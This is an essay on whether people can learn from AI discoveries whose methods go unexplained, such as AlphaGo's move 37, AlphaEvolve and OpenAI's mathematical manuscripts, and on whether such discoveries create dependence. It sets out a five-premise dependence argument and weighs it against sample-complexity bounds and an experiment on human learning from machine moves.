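# Learning from machine discoveries when the method is not explained, and the risk of dependence

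## Results, methods and explanations

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have produced board-game moves, protein structures, algorithms and mathematical proofs that people had not found, and often nobody can follow how the system reached them. This raises the questions of what people can learn from such discoveries and whether they will come to rely on the machine for the next one. The answers depend on what is missing when a discovery is not explained.

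The usual example comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit (a stone set diagonally against an opposing stone) on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever played one. One commentator thought it was a mistake, and Lee spent nearly fifteen minutes on his reply. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where the program needed it.

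Everyone who watched the game saw AlphaGo's move, and some people soon began to understand why it worked. Fan Hui, the European champion who was advising DeepMind, needed about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the eighteen black stones already on the board. But nobody learned how to find the next such move. DeepMind was fairly open about how it had built the program. As Hassabis describes it, AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible from the games of human experts, played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and then, in a real game, searched only the most promising lines. That describes how to build a program, but a player cannot carry it out at the board, and it does not explain why AlphaGo played on that particular point rather than a neighbouring one. Lee's own move 78, which won him the fourth game, was just as rare by Google's estimate, at 1 in 10,000, but other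 players could ask him what he had been thinking.

### What a discoverer can hand over

The result is the thing discovered, such as a move, a molecule, a design or a proof. An explanation is an account of why the result holds or works. The method is the procedure or reasoning that led to the result and that someone could apply to a new problem. Scientists who publish a discovery usually provide some of each, but the three do not always come together, as the examples of a drug, an algorithm and a proof show.

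In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium salts calmed patients with mania. He had been looking for a toxin that he supposed manic patients passed in their urine, and he injected guinea pigs with lithium urate largely because that salt dissolves well. The animals became lethargic, so he tried lithium on patients. Psychiatrists still prescribe it, and pharmacologists still disagree about how it works. Medicine gained a result without an explanation, and without much of a method, since nobody could expect to find another psychiatric drug by repeating Cade's mistaken reasoning.

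The algorithm concerns matrix multiplication, the operation on grids of numbers that takes up most of the computing in a neural network. One way to measure its efficiency is to count the multiplications of single numbers it needs. The standard procedure needs 64 for two four-by-four matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice reduces the four-by-four case to 7 × 7 = 49. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better computer programs, found a scheme with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can confirm that the scheme works by multiplying it out, but this does not show why 48 multiplications are enough or whether 47 would be. The people who run AlphaEvolve do have a method for finding such results, which they can apply to other problems, and Hassabis reports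 trials on problems from data centres to quantum computing. They have this method before a given run produces any result, and without an explanation of what the run finds.

An explanation can come without a method, as in the game of Hex, where each player tries to connect one pair of opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of stones. In the late 1940s the mathematician John Nash proved that the player who moves first can always force a win. Hex cannot end in a draw, so one of the two players must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first player could put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow the second player's strategy. (If the strategy ever required the point where the ignored stone sits, the first player would put a new stone anywhere else.) An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win. But both players cannot win, so the winning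 strategy must belong to the first player. The proof explains why the first player can win, but it provides neither a winning strategy nor a practical way to find one on a full-sized board.

Explaining how a model reached its prediction is different from explaining the phenomenon it predicts, a distinction Buijsman and Durán (2024) discuss in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. Their example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. They cite structural biologists who point out that the program learned the outcomes of folding and not the energies that drive it, so it will correctly predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain without the iron-bearing haem group that the chain needs to take that shape in nature. A biochemist could have all of AlphaFold's predictions and still lack an explanation of how proteins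 fold. Even a complete record of the program's internal steps might not provide one, if the program learned a set of correlations.

People can also explain a result correctly in a way that is unrelated to how the machine found it. Fan Hui's reading of move 37 was about the position on the board, and it could be correct even if AlphaGo chose the move in some other way. In what follows, "explanation" means an account of why a result works, and "method" means how the machine found it.

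### Opacity and where it comes from

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t when X does not know at t "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", which are roughly those that bear on whether its outcome deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all. Because the definition is relative to a person and a time, a program can be opaque to the doctor who uses it and much less so to the engineer who wrote it, and a process that is opaque now may not be in ten years.

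Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition unclear on its most important point, what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large chunks of a computation, such as the state of a simulated climate at each date, there are few enough for scientists to inspect them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, no one could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when people cannot check its correctness by hand. Beisbart considers this still too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

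His version works better here because it comes in degrees and covers understanding as well as checking. It also shows why the purpose has to be stated. Someone who wants to know whether a bridge design is sound needs to know different elements of the design process from someone who wants to design the next bridge. For learning, the relevant elements are those a person would need to find further results. Beisbart worries that tying relevance to people's projects makes opacity depend on arbitrary interests. That is a fair objection to a general definition, but a much weaker one when everyone has the same project.

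None of these definitions depends on why the person lacks the knowledge, although in practice the reason determines what would help.

Sometimes people could understand a method, but its owner keeps it secret. The remedy is disclosure, which the owner may volunteer, sell or be legally compelled to make. Without disclosure, outsiders can try reverse engineering, which means working out how a thing works, or how someone made it, from the thing itself. Disclosure also has to be thorough. Malone notes in *AI's black box problem* that particle physicists often build their own machine-learning tools and share them openly, unlike the makers of many commercial systems. Even so, Malone adds, a colleague who wants to reproduce a result may need the data, the code, the model's design, the conditions of its training and the computing environment.

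Sometimes the process is public but too long for any person to work through. Humphreys writes that the computations in most simulations are so fast and so complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. A famous case in mathematics is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that went through more than a thousand configurations. The procedure was not secret, and a mathematician could have understood any single step, but as Beisbart recounts, no human could do the computer's part of the work in a reasonable time.

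Disclosure does not help with a process of this kind, because the difficulty is its length. A second computer can check that the first one's work is correct, but the process remains just as long. A shorter route would help. Humphreys discusses the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, whose equations scientists have to solve by numerical computation. He argues that if mathematicians found functions that solved such equations directly, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. But they can't count on finding a shorter route, and there may not be one.

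The hardest case is a process that uses concepts people do not have. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could pick out turbulence or temperature. The tape would record every step, but a reader who lacked the concept of temperature would not find it by reading faster or with a large team. Neural networks put people in a similar position. They work through numerical weights, millions of them in a typical model and trillions in the largest, according to Buijsman and Durán. Outside neuroscience, these weights do not explicitly represent any quantity that a scientist would recognise, so an engineer can print them all out without understanding the network any better.

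The remedy is to form the missing concept and teach it, which people have sometimes managed to do. In 2021 mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a neural network to predict one property of knots, the signature, from a list of geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, far above chance, and its predictions depended mostly on three of the measurements. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the "natural slope" of a knot, and proved a theorem relating it to the signature. Their task was easier than forming a missing concept in general, because the network's inputs already had names. Whether humans could acquire every concept that a machine might use is an open question, which Humphreys raises in a footnote about "alien categories" but does not try to settle.

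Real cases mix these causes. Secrecy explains little about move 37. The length of AlphaGo's search explains some of it, and probably more is explained by the fact that its networks scored positions in numbers rather than in the terms Go players use. But the concepts behind the move cannot have been entirely alien if Fan Hui saw its point in ten seconds.

### Knowing, understanding and being able to do it again

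Whether a process is opaque depends on the person. What that person learns from it is a separate question, and "knowing about" a discovery can mean several different things.

The thinnest is knowing that something is so. Verification, which means establishing that a result is correct, is enough for that. Anybody with good grounds for trusting the computer check knows that four colours suffice, and the same goes for theorems with a formal proof, one in a language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding why is more demanding. The philosopher Alison Hills, on whose work Beisbart draws, ties it to a set of abilities, among them putting the explanation into one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case where the details differ. On this view a student who can recite Nash's argument about Hex does not yet understand it. One who can say whether it carries over to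 chess does. (It does not: chess allows draws, and having to move is sometimes a disadvantage.)

Being able to produce a result again is different from having the result or being able to explain it. A commentator may explain a brilliant Go move clearly but never find one in play, while a strong professional may find such moves regularly and give little reason except that the shape looked right. AlphaEvolve's operators can produce results again in a sense, but only together with the system, and they would lose that ability if they lost the system.

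Scientists disagree about how much explanation they need. David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that he would rank reproducibility above interpretability. This seems right, or at least defensible, as a standard for accepting a result, because if independent groups get the same answer under varied conditions, that is good evidence for it even if no one can interpret the model. But reproducibility is not enough for learning, because a physicist who reruns the model and gets the same number has more reason to believe it but is no closer to producing the next one without the model.

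Learning therefore needs a stricter test. People have learned from a discovery if, without the machine, they do better on new cases than they did before. Doing better can mean finding further results or answering questions about why the first one works, so the test covers both ability and understanding. People can pass it without putting anything into words. The definition should leave open whether they can pass after seeing only results, because that is a question for experiments.

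When testing whether someone has learned from a discovery, it matters a lot how new the cases are. A Go player can repeat move 37 in the identical position from memory alone, so it is better evidence of learning if the player uses a fifth-line shoulder hit in a different position where it works and avoids it where it does not. Machines can also fail on new cases. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network that accurately replaced part of a climate model but could not handle temperatures above those in its training data, in this case a sea-surface warming of more than 4 degrees.

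The machine must be absent because a test taken with it switched on measures the person and the machine together. Such a test cannot distinguish a person who has learned something from one who is passing on the machine's answers. Some readers will find this condition unfair, since nobody asks an astronomer to work without a telescope and lithium helps patients whether or not anyone can explain it, but these are examples of benefit rather than learning. The comparison with "before" must also account for practice, because players, chemists and mathematicians get better with it anyway. A fair test therefore compares people who saw the machine's discoveries with similar people who spent the same time working without them.

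## The argument that unexplained discoveries create dependence

Several writers have argued that people will end up depending on a machine if discoveries they cannot learn from pile up and only the machine can supply the next one. These writers tend to state only one or two steps of the argument. The full argument has five premises.

1. Some AI systems make discoveries that people cannot make, by methods that the owner withholds or that people cannot follow.
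2. Results without the method do not teach people to make further such discoveries.
3. People who lack the method cannot check, repair or extend the results without the machine.
4. So they go on relying on the machine and its owner, and their own capacity declines.
5. This reliance is worse than the reliance on tools and experts that people already accept.

"Dependence" here means that people cannot obtain, check or repair some kind of result without the machine. The argument needs premise 5 because people already rely on many things they do not understand, so someone could accept the first four premises without seeing a problem.

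### Where the argument comes from

Complaints about inscrutable programs are older than modern machine learning. An essay in Eurozine revisits a conversation between two computer scientists, Klaus Haefner and Joseph Weizenbaum, that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* printed in 1987. The magazine's editor, Michael Haller, remarked that complex operations were often impenetrable even to the programmers who had written them, so people resorted to asking what output certain data produced. His remark was about opacity, and the step from opacity to dependence is easier to find in a piece of fiction.

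In June 2000 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published a one-page story in *Nature*, "Catching crumbs from the table", written as an editorial in a scientific journal of the future. Nobody has sent the journal any original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", made far more intelligent by a gene therapy they received as embryos, do the science and share it by a "digital neural transfer" that works only in brains like theirs. Human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers. Human scientists have therefore turned to interpreting metahuman work. Some decipher papers, others take devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them, and still others observe laboratories from a distance, including a giant collider under the Gobi Desert. They study the collider with a portable neutrino detector, a metahuman device that they also do not understand.

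The editorial defends this work against critics who call it a waste of time and compare it to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were available. It replies that humans are not competing with metahumans, that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did, and that humans may notice uses that metahumans would overlook, such as a therapy that would let ordinary people upgrade their minds gradually. It also reports that experiments have confirmed one interpretation of some decade-old papers on genetics, and that people have learned something from the devices about building things molecule by molecule. So premise 2 is not quite true even in the story, because Chiang's humans do learn from unexplained results, though too little and too late to make original discoveries again.

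4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics*, written by a theoretical physicist, likens the work of Chiang's scientists to the physicist's own. The physicist uses Feynman diagrams to work out the probabilities of particle collisions. The diagrams give the right formulas, but slowly, so the physicist studies those formulas for patterns that might lead to a quicker method. Every pattern is already implicit in the diagrams, but in a form that people cannot use. The parallel is encouraging, but there is an important difference, because the physicist also has the slow method and can use it to produce more formulas whenever a pattern needs testing, while Chiang's scientists cannot get new examples on demand.

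A mathematical proof certifies that a statement is true and explains why. Cook's *Splitting proofs in two* quotes a 2005 passage in which the writer Dana Mackenzie suggested that computers might take over the certifying and leave mathematicians to look for the explanation. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz was more pessimistic. He wrote in 2006 that even when mathematicians could tell what was true, they were "less and less able to understand why", and he expected the problem to spread to physics, then to biology and the social sciences. The journalist John Horgan recounts Strogatz's view in a column that borrows his title, *The End of Insight*.

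Strogatz ended his essay by predicting an age of authoritarianism that would come from science itself. The blog Perceiving Wholes (2006) soon replied that mathematics would merely become more like other sciences, where facts have always come before theories. This is a fair reply to the claim that insight is over. It is a weaker reply to the point about authority, because anyone can drop a rock to see that it falls, but most people would have to take a computer's theorem on trust.

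He returned to the theme twelve years later, after DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone and beat a leading conventional program. Strogatz (2018), in *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine*, complained that AlphaZero seemed to have found important principles of chess but could not share them. He then imagined a general-purpose successor, AlphaInfinity, whose proofs would at first be clear enough for people to learn from. But it would keep getting faster while human brains did not, and scientists would end up as spectators before an oracle. He also accepted that people could check the oracle's predictions against experiments and observations, which gives up much of what premise 3 says about checking.

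David Weinberger, a philosopher who writes about technology, accepts most of the same facts but worries much less. In 2019, *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding*, an excerpt from his book *Everyday Chaos*, presented the loss of understanding as the tradeoff for a benefit. Two years later, in an essay for Aeon, he described two views of inexplicability. People can treat it as a drawback they tolerate in return for useful predictions. Or they can conclude that the models work because the world is a tangle of particulars that no short rule sums up, and the models can capture more of those particulars than a person can. In *A Plea for Inexplicability*, Weinberger takes the second view and calls the world "the ultimate black box".

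Weinberger's Aeon essay supports the dependence argument better than Strogatz does, though Weinberger is not arguing for it. When people learn an ordinary generalisation, they can apply it to a new case themselves. Weinberger observes that people can usually apply a model's generalisations only by running the model. He imagines a pattern of veins in the eye that predicts arthritis, but only if fifty other factors in the patient's record have the right values, and the right value for each may depend on the others. Even if each factor were a simple yes or no, there would be about a quadrillion combinations. No doctor could learn that rule, so doctors would have to run the model for every new patient. The example does not show how much of the world is like this. The network that predicted the signature of knots might have looked just as hopeless to learn from until mathematicians found that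 its predictions depended mostly on three measurements.

### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, gave the problem the name most people now use, "intellectual debt", which builds up when people use answers before anyone can explain them. Zittrain (2019), in *Intellectual Debt*, adapted the term from "technical debt", which programmers use for the later work that quick fixes create. Medicine has long relied on unexplained answers (aspirin went without an explanation for most of a century), and Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for that reason. He compares machine learning at its best to a Magic 8-Ball, the fortune-telling toy, that happens to be consistently right. Others had covered what happens when AI goes wrong, but in both this essay and his companion piece for the *New Yorker* that month, *The Hidden Costs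 of Automated Thinking*, Zittrain asks what happens when it "gets it right".

Without a theory, people get no warning of where an answer will fail. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. A second concern is that companies, which hold much of the data, may be content with answers that work, leaving fewer researchers to find the theory.

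The word "debt" is apt mainly because systems use one another's answers as inputs. Zittrain's example is a used book on the genetics of flies, which the biologist Michael Eisen found on sale at Amazon in 2011 for more than $1.7 million. Two sellers were setting prices automatically. One charged 99.83 per cent of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059 per cent of the first one's. Each rule made sense for the seller who used it, but together they drove the price to an absurd level. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by nearly 27 per cent. At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

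Eisen could work out both rules from the prices alone, but he probably could not have if each seller had used a learned model with hundreds of inputs. When one opaque system takes another's output as data, errors in the first become inputs to the second, and anyone explaining the second must also explain the first. Zittrain sees the problem grow in the same way with drugs whose mechanisms are unknown. A hundred such drugs make 4,950 pairs to test for harmful interactions, and if larger combinations matter too, every new drug doubles the number of possible combinations.

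His evidence for this compounding is thin. It is mostly the book and the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, and he grants that the booksellers' programs involved no sophisticated machine learning. Compounding also has different effects in different fields. A proof that relies on a computer-checked theorem is no less certain if nobody understands that theorem's proof, so the debt grows only in that mathematicians have more to explain. In medicine or finance, a model may be right for years and then stop being right, and everything that relies on it may then be wrong too.

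Zittrain thinks people can clear the debt. He proposes a public balance sheet that records where institutions are using answers without theories, and he suggests that the owners of widely used systems deposit their hidden data and algorithms where academics could study them. Both ideas assume that the explanations exist and that somebody would look for them, though Weinberger might disagree with the first assumption.

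### What people could do if the machine were withdrawn

None of these writers says exactly what people would be unable to do without the machine. One way to find out is to imagine that people lose access to it tomorrow, because its owner shuts it down or raises the price, or because a government bans it. They might lose any of four abilities: using old results, checking them, repairing them and finding new ones.

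Most existing results would remain usable if the machines that produced them were switched off. AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme would still work, as would a machine-designed drug or alloy, provided someone had kept the recipe. The exception is a result that people can use only by running the machine. In his Aeon essay, Weinberger imagines "DeepMetab", a model of human metabolism that doctors consult about each patient. Without it, they would have a record of its past answers but no answers for new patients. AlphaFold is an intermediate case. Biologists could keep the millions of protein shapes that DeepMind has published, but they would have to run the program again for newly designed proteins.

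People can also often check a result without the machine that found it. A mathematician can check the matrix scheme on paper, and a hospital can run a trial of a drug. Checking a long formal proof requires a computer, but an ordinary one with a checking program is enough. A forecast for thirty years from now would be more of a problem, because people could check it only when it was no longer useful.

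Repair means getting a result to work again after it has failed or circumstances have changed, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic or a reader finds a gap in a proof. It requires more understanding than checking, because the person has to know which parts can change without spoiling the rest. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that it has not released. A day later it withdrew three of them over a sign error, and fourteen others appeared in corrected versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). An outsider can spot a wrong sign, but their ability to repair the theorem without the model depends on how well they understand the rest of the argument.

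The last position is finding new results, which the definition of learning in the previous section was meant to test. People would not necessarily lose this ability first. A chemist who cannot repair a machine's molecule might still discover a different one by ordinary methods. But if people could not find new results of the kind the machine supplied, the supply would stop.

Since old results usually survive, the argument is mainly about the other three positions. It is less hypothetical than it sounds, because mathematicians outside OpenAI are already without the machine. They have never had the model that wrote those manuscripts, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company has given no date for releasing it.

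### What premises 2 to 5 need

Read strictly, premise 2 is the claim that people learn nothing about finding further results from results alone. A single good experiment could refute it by showing that people who had seen only results passed the test of learning described earlier. But a modest effect would not defeat the argument, which depends only on the weaker claim that people learn too little from results to do without the machine. To refute that claim, the gains would have to be large enough for people to start making discoveries of the same kind themselves.

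Premise 3 groups checking, repairing and extending together, although people may be able to do one and not the others. Extending a result means applying it to similar cases, for example going from four-by-four matrices to five-by-five, which is a smaller step than making the new discoveries in premise 2. The premise is false of any field where people without the method routinely do all three. If they can check results but not repair or extend them, they are still dependent, but they can tell when a result is wrong.

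Premise 4 claims that the reliance continues and that people get worse. The second claim seems to conflict with premise 1, because people cannot lose an ability they never had. If nobody could have made the machine's discoveries anyway, the ability that declines must be a related one, such as solving easier problems, judging whether a result is good or training students to do either. That is plausible, and studies of skill loss have looked for it in several occupations. If people in some field used the machine heavily for years and could still do as well without it as they did before, that would be strong evidence against this claim.

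The words "and its owner" in premise 4 also need defending. Zittrain points out that ordinary debt shifts control from the borrower to the lender, and he expects intellectual debt to shift control in a similar way. But a lender's power depends on having few competitors. If several companies offered comparable systems, or one published a system that anybody could run, people might depend on machines without depending much on any one owner.

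Premise 5 compares these machines with the telescopes, drugs and specialists that people rely on now, so it depends on there being a relevant difference between them. Horgan doubts that there is one. He says science has always been more about power than understanding, and that physicists have built all sorts of devices on quantum mechanics even though the theory "makes no sense". He also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that most of what people do is competence without comprehension. The quantum example is weaker than it looks, because any physicist can calculate with the theory and teach a student to do the same, even though physicists disagree about what it means. They have the method but lack an explanation, while the dependence argument concerns people who have neither. To refute premise 5, a critic would need a past case in which people lacked both and suffered no serious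 harm from it.

### How far premise 1 is true

Strogatz and Weinberger had to imagine their oracles, but by late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on whether AI systems make discoveries that people cannot. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI claimed solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems, and put the computing cost at roughly $2,000 at the rates it charged for an existing model. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Many of these claims come from the companies and still await independent checks, so the exact number of discoveries is uncertain, but AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme is beyond dispute.

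It is harder to show that people could not have made a discovery than that they had not made it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the sense that mathematicians require. The model built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, had developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told the *Economist* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s", as quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. On that view people could have found the proof, but too few of them were trying. That shortage still leaves people dependent on the machine, because the argument requires only that they would not have reached the result in any useful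 time.

The claim that people cannot follow the methods has a mixed record. The Dish's *When Computers Outsmart Us* (2013) quotes the scientist Samuel Arbesman, who wrote that year that a program called Eureqa had found equations that nobody really understood. A year later a computer settled part of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős about endless sequences of +1 and −1, with a proof as long as the whole of Wikipedia. Marginal Revolution's *Are computers coming up with answers we cannot understand?* (2014) took this as a sign that they are, at least in mathematics. In 2015 Terence Tao proved the full conjecture by a different method that other mathematicians could follow, although nobody had come to understand the computer's proof any better.

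In *Beyond Human*, the philosopher Beatrice Fazi (2020) argues that human ways of representing things no longer constrain the procedures of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. That may be right about what happens inside the network. It is less convincing about the newest mathematical systems as a whole, because they write their proofs in the notation mathematicians use, and the definitions and lemmas have to make sense in that notation.

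With these systems, outsiders also lack the method for the simpler reason that OpenAI has not disclosed it. The company put about 4,000 problems to the model behind the 722 manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI has neither named the model nor published the prompts. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of those families, or fewer than 3 per cent. Human mathematicians seldom publish their false starts either, but students can ask about them in person, and a good deal of mathematical method passes between generations this way.

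In the Yang-Mills case, OpenAI's secrecy also covered the explanation. OpenAI gave the model's 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who at first released only about a million lines of computer code confirming the logic. They said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They published it about a month later, under pressure, as Peter Woit of Columbia University describes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. (Woit also disputes that the result settles the part of the prize problem that OpenAI said it did.) Before the proof was published, outsiders had no way to understand it, and afterward they faced the same difficulty as the committee.

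Within hours of the code's release, Woit writes in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups were using AI agents to reverse-engineer the code and write their own explanatory documents, which they made public. This weakened OpenAI's control over the explanation and made the groups less dependent on the company, but they still relied on AI as much as before.

Premise 1 is therefore true in a weaker form than its wording suggests. AI systems do produce results that people had not reached and probably would not have reached soon, and people outside the companies do not have the methods. The companies are partly choosing to withhold them, and mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London in late October resented this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that they complained of secrecy and of papers almost impenetrable to human minds.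 Publishing everything would end the secrecy. OpenAI does not seem to expect it to solve the problem of impenetrable papers, since it also plans to pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the major results, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

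## Learning from results alone, and what explanations add

According to Premise 2, results without the method do not teach people to make further discoveries of the same kind. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this question, namely how many examples a learner needs to work out the rule behind them.

### How many examples a rule takes

Suppose a machine can tell which chemical compounds kill a certain bacterium. Its owner publishes a list of compounds, each marked as a success or a failure, and keeps the rule secret. A chemist who wants the rule could write down a set of candidate rules and cross out every one that gets a published compound wrong. After enough compounds, any rule still on the list should be a good one. If the examples are a random sample, this many are enough:

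m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples and |H| is the number of candidate rules at the start. ε (epsilon) is the error rate the chemist will accept, meaning the share of new compounds the surviving rule may get wrong. δ (delta) is the risk the chemist will accept that an unlucky sample leaves a rule with a higher error rate on the list. ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly as the number inside it grows.

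The formula follows from a short argument. A rule that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of all compounds has less than a 1 − ε chance of being right about a random example. Its chance of being right about all m examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). The chemist wants this chance to be at most δ, and solving for m gives the formula.

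If ε and δ are both 0.05, the chemist wants to be 95 per cent sure of a rule that is right at least 95 per cent of the time. If the candidates are all the rules that can be written in 20 binary digits, there are 2^20, or about a million, and about 338 examples suffice. If the rules can be a million binary digits long, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, and the number of examples rises to about 13.9 million. Someone who studied one example every ten seconds for eight hours a day would finish 338 in under an hour and 13.9 million in about thirteen years.

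Learning from examples alone is therefore promising when the rule has a short description, since doubling the number of candidate rules adds only about 14 examples to the number needed. Without a short description, the number needed becomes hopelessly large. Weinberger's imagined test for arthritis had about a quadrillion combinations of factors. If each combination could be positive or negative regardless of the others, the formula would require about 16 quadrillion examples, which is more than the number of patients who have ever lived.

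These numbers are sufficient, but a learner with a good idea of where to look may need far fewer examples. The formula assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. If it is not, the chemist may cross out the whole list. This could easily happen when a machine uses a concept that people lack, because nobody can write down a rule about temperature before having the idea of temperature. The formula also counts only examples, so it ignores how much work it takes to test a million candidates by hand.

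The assumption that the sample is random is probably the least realistic. Companies choose which results to publish and have a strong incentive to favor successes. A list of only successes, however long, can't rule out the candidate "every compound works".

### Reading answers and asking questions

Someone who can ask the machine questions is usually much better off than someone who only reads its published results. Suppose the machine can correctly predict whether a new alloy will crack at any load on a scale from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to find the cracking point to within 1/1024. The engineer first asks about 0.5. If the machine predicts that the alloy will hold, the cracking point is in the upper half, so the engineer asks about 0.75 next. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024.

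Now suppose the engineer can only read a list of loads that somebody picked at random, each marked "held" or "cracked". The cracking point lies between the highest load that held and the lowest that cracked. With m loads on the list, the nearest one on each side is about 1/m away on average, so the gap is about 2/m. Narrowing the gap to 1/1024 takes about 2,000 examples, or nearly 5,000 if the engineer wants to be 95 per cent sure. The difference between the number of questions and the number of random examples needed grows quickly with precision. An accuracy of about one part in a million takes 20 questions or about 2 million random examples.

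Questions do not always help this much. A lock with 1,024 combinations may take 1,023 guesses, because each wrong guess eliminates only one combination, while a single published success reveals the right one. But many scientific rules are more like the cracking point than the lock, because a well-chosen case can eliminate a large share of the possibilities.

The engineer may not need the machine for this. Anyone with a press and a supply of the alloy can test ten loads and get the same ten results. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible where people can neither question the machine nor run the tests themselves, because the tests cost too much or they don't know how.

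### People who learned from a machine's moves

People do not learn by crossing rules off a list, so the formula cannot show what they would learn from a real machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* with 1,155 people recruited online, whose pay depended partly on their results.

The participants played a game on "reward networks". Each network had 12 nodes joined by 30 links, and each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. A player made ten moves and could see only the links leading out of the nodes already visited. Someone who always took the best available link could earn 200 points a move, or 2,000 in all. Players could reach the 400-point links only after at least three losses of 50. A player who took those losses in the first three moves and then collected 400 seven times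 would earn 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected few to find this strategy.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, every player was human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were small neural networks that had learned the game by trial and error. The networks discovered the cautious strategy first and the better one later. Their training took about five minutes on a graphics chip. The humans in the first generation also had five minutes, enough for six practice games.

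Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones. On each of four networks, they watched a replay of their chosen player's moves, copied it, tried the network themselves and compared the two solutions. They then played four new networks alone, and the next generation learned from these games. No one saw the same network twice, except when copying a replay, so memorising a path did not help. Players also wrote down their strategy, but the researchers did not pass these notes on, so learners had only moves and scores.

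Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned the strategy much more often in the mixed populations. In 9 of these 15 populations, some players used it in every later generation, although the machines played only in the first. In the other 6, someone in the second generation learned it, but it later died out. About 90 per cent of the players who could choose to learn from a machine did so, and every player in the last generation could trace their lessons back to a machine.

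Brinkmann and colleagues estimate that players in the later generations of mixed populations scored about 309 points more per network than those in human-only populations. The difference was about 405 points in the generation that learned directly from the machines and about 229 in the last, but the margins of error overlap, so the decline may be chance. In each generation of the mixed populations, roughly 30 to 50 per cent of people described, in their own words, the strategy of accepting losses, while almost nobody in the human-only populations did. The readers who classified the players' notes did not know which population each note came from.

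The experiment is a fair test of learning because the players worked without the machine, on networks they had not seen, and the comparison group had the same amount of practice. Nobody told the players why the machine's moves were good, and they did not need to know how the neural networks had been trained. Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that people learn nothing about new cases from results alone.

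But what they learned was how to apply one discovery to more networks of the same kind. The experiment does not show that they got better at discovering surprising strategies in other games, which is closer to what the dependence argument is about. A replay also reveals more than many published results do, because it shows every step in order, including the losses, which makes it more like a full proof than the statement of a theorem.

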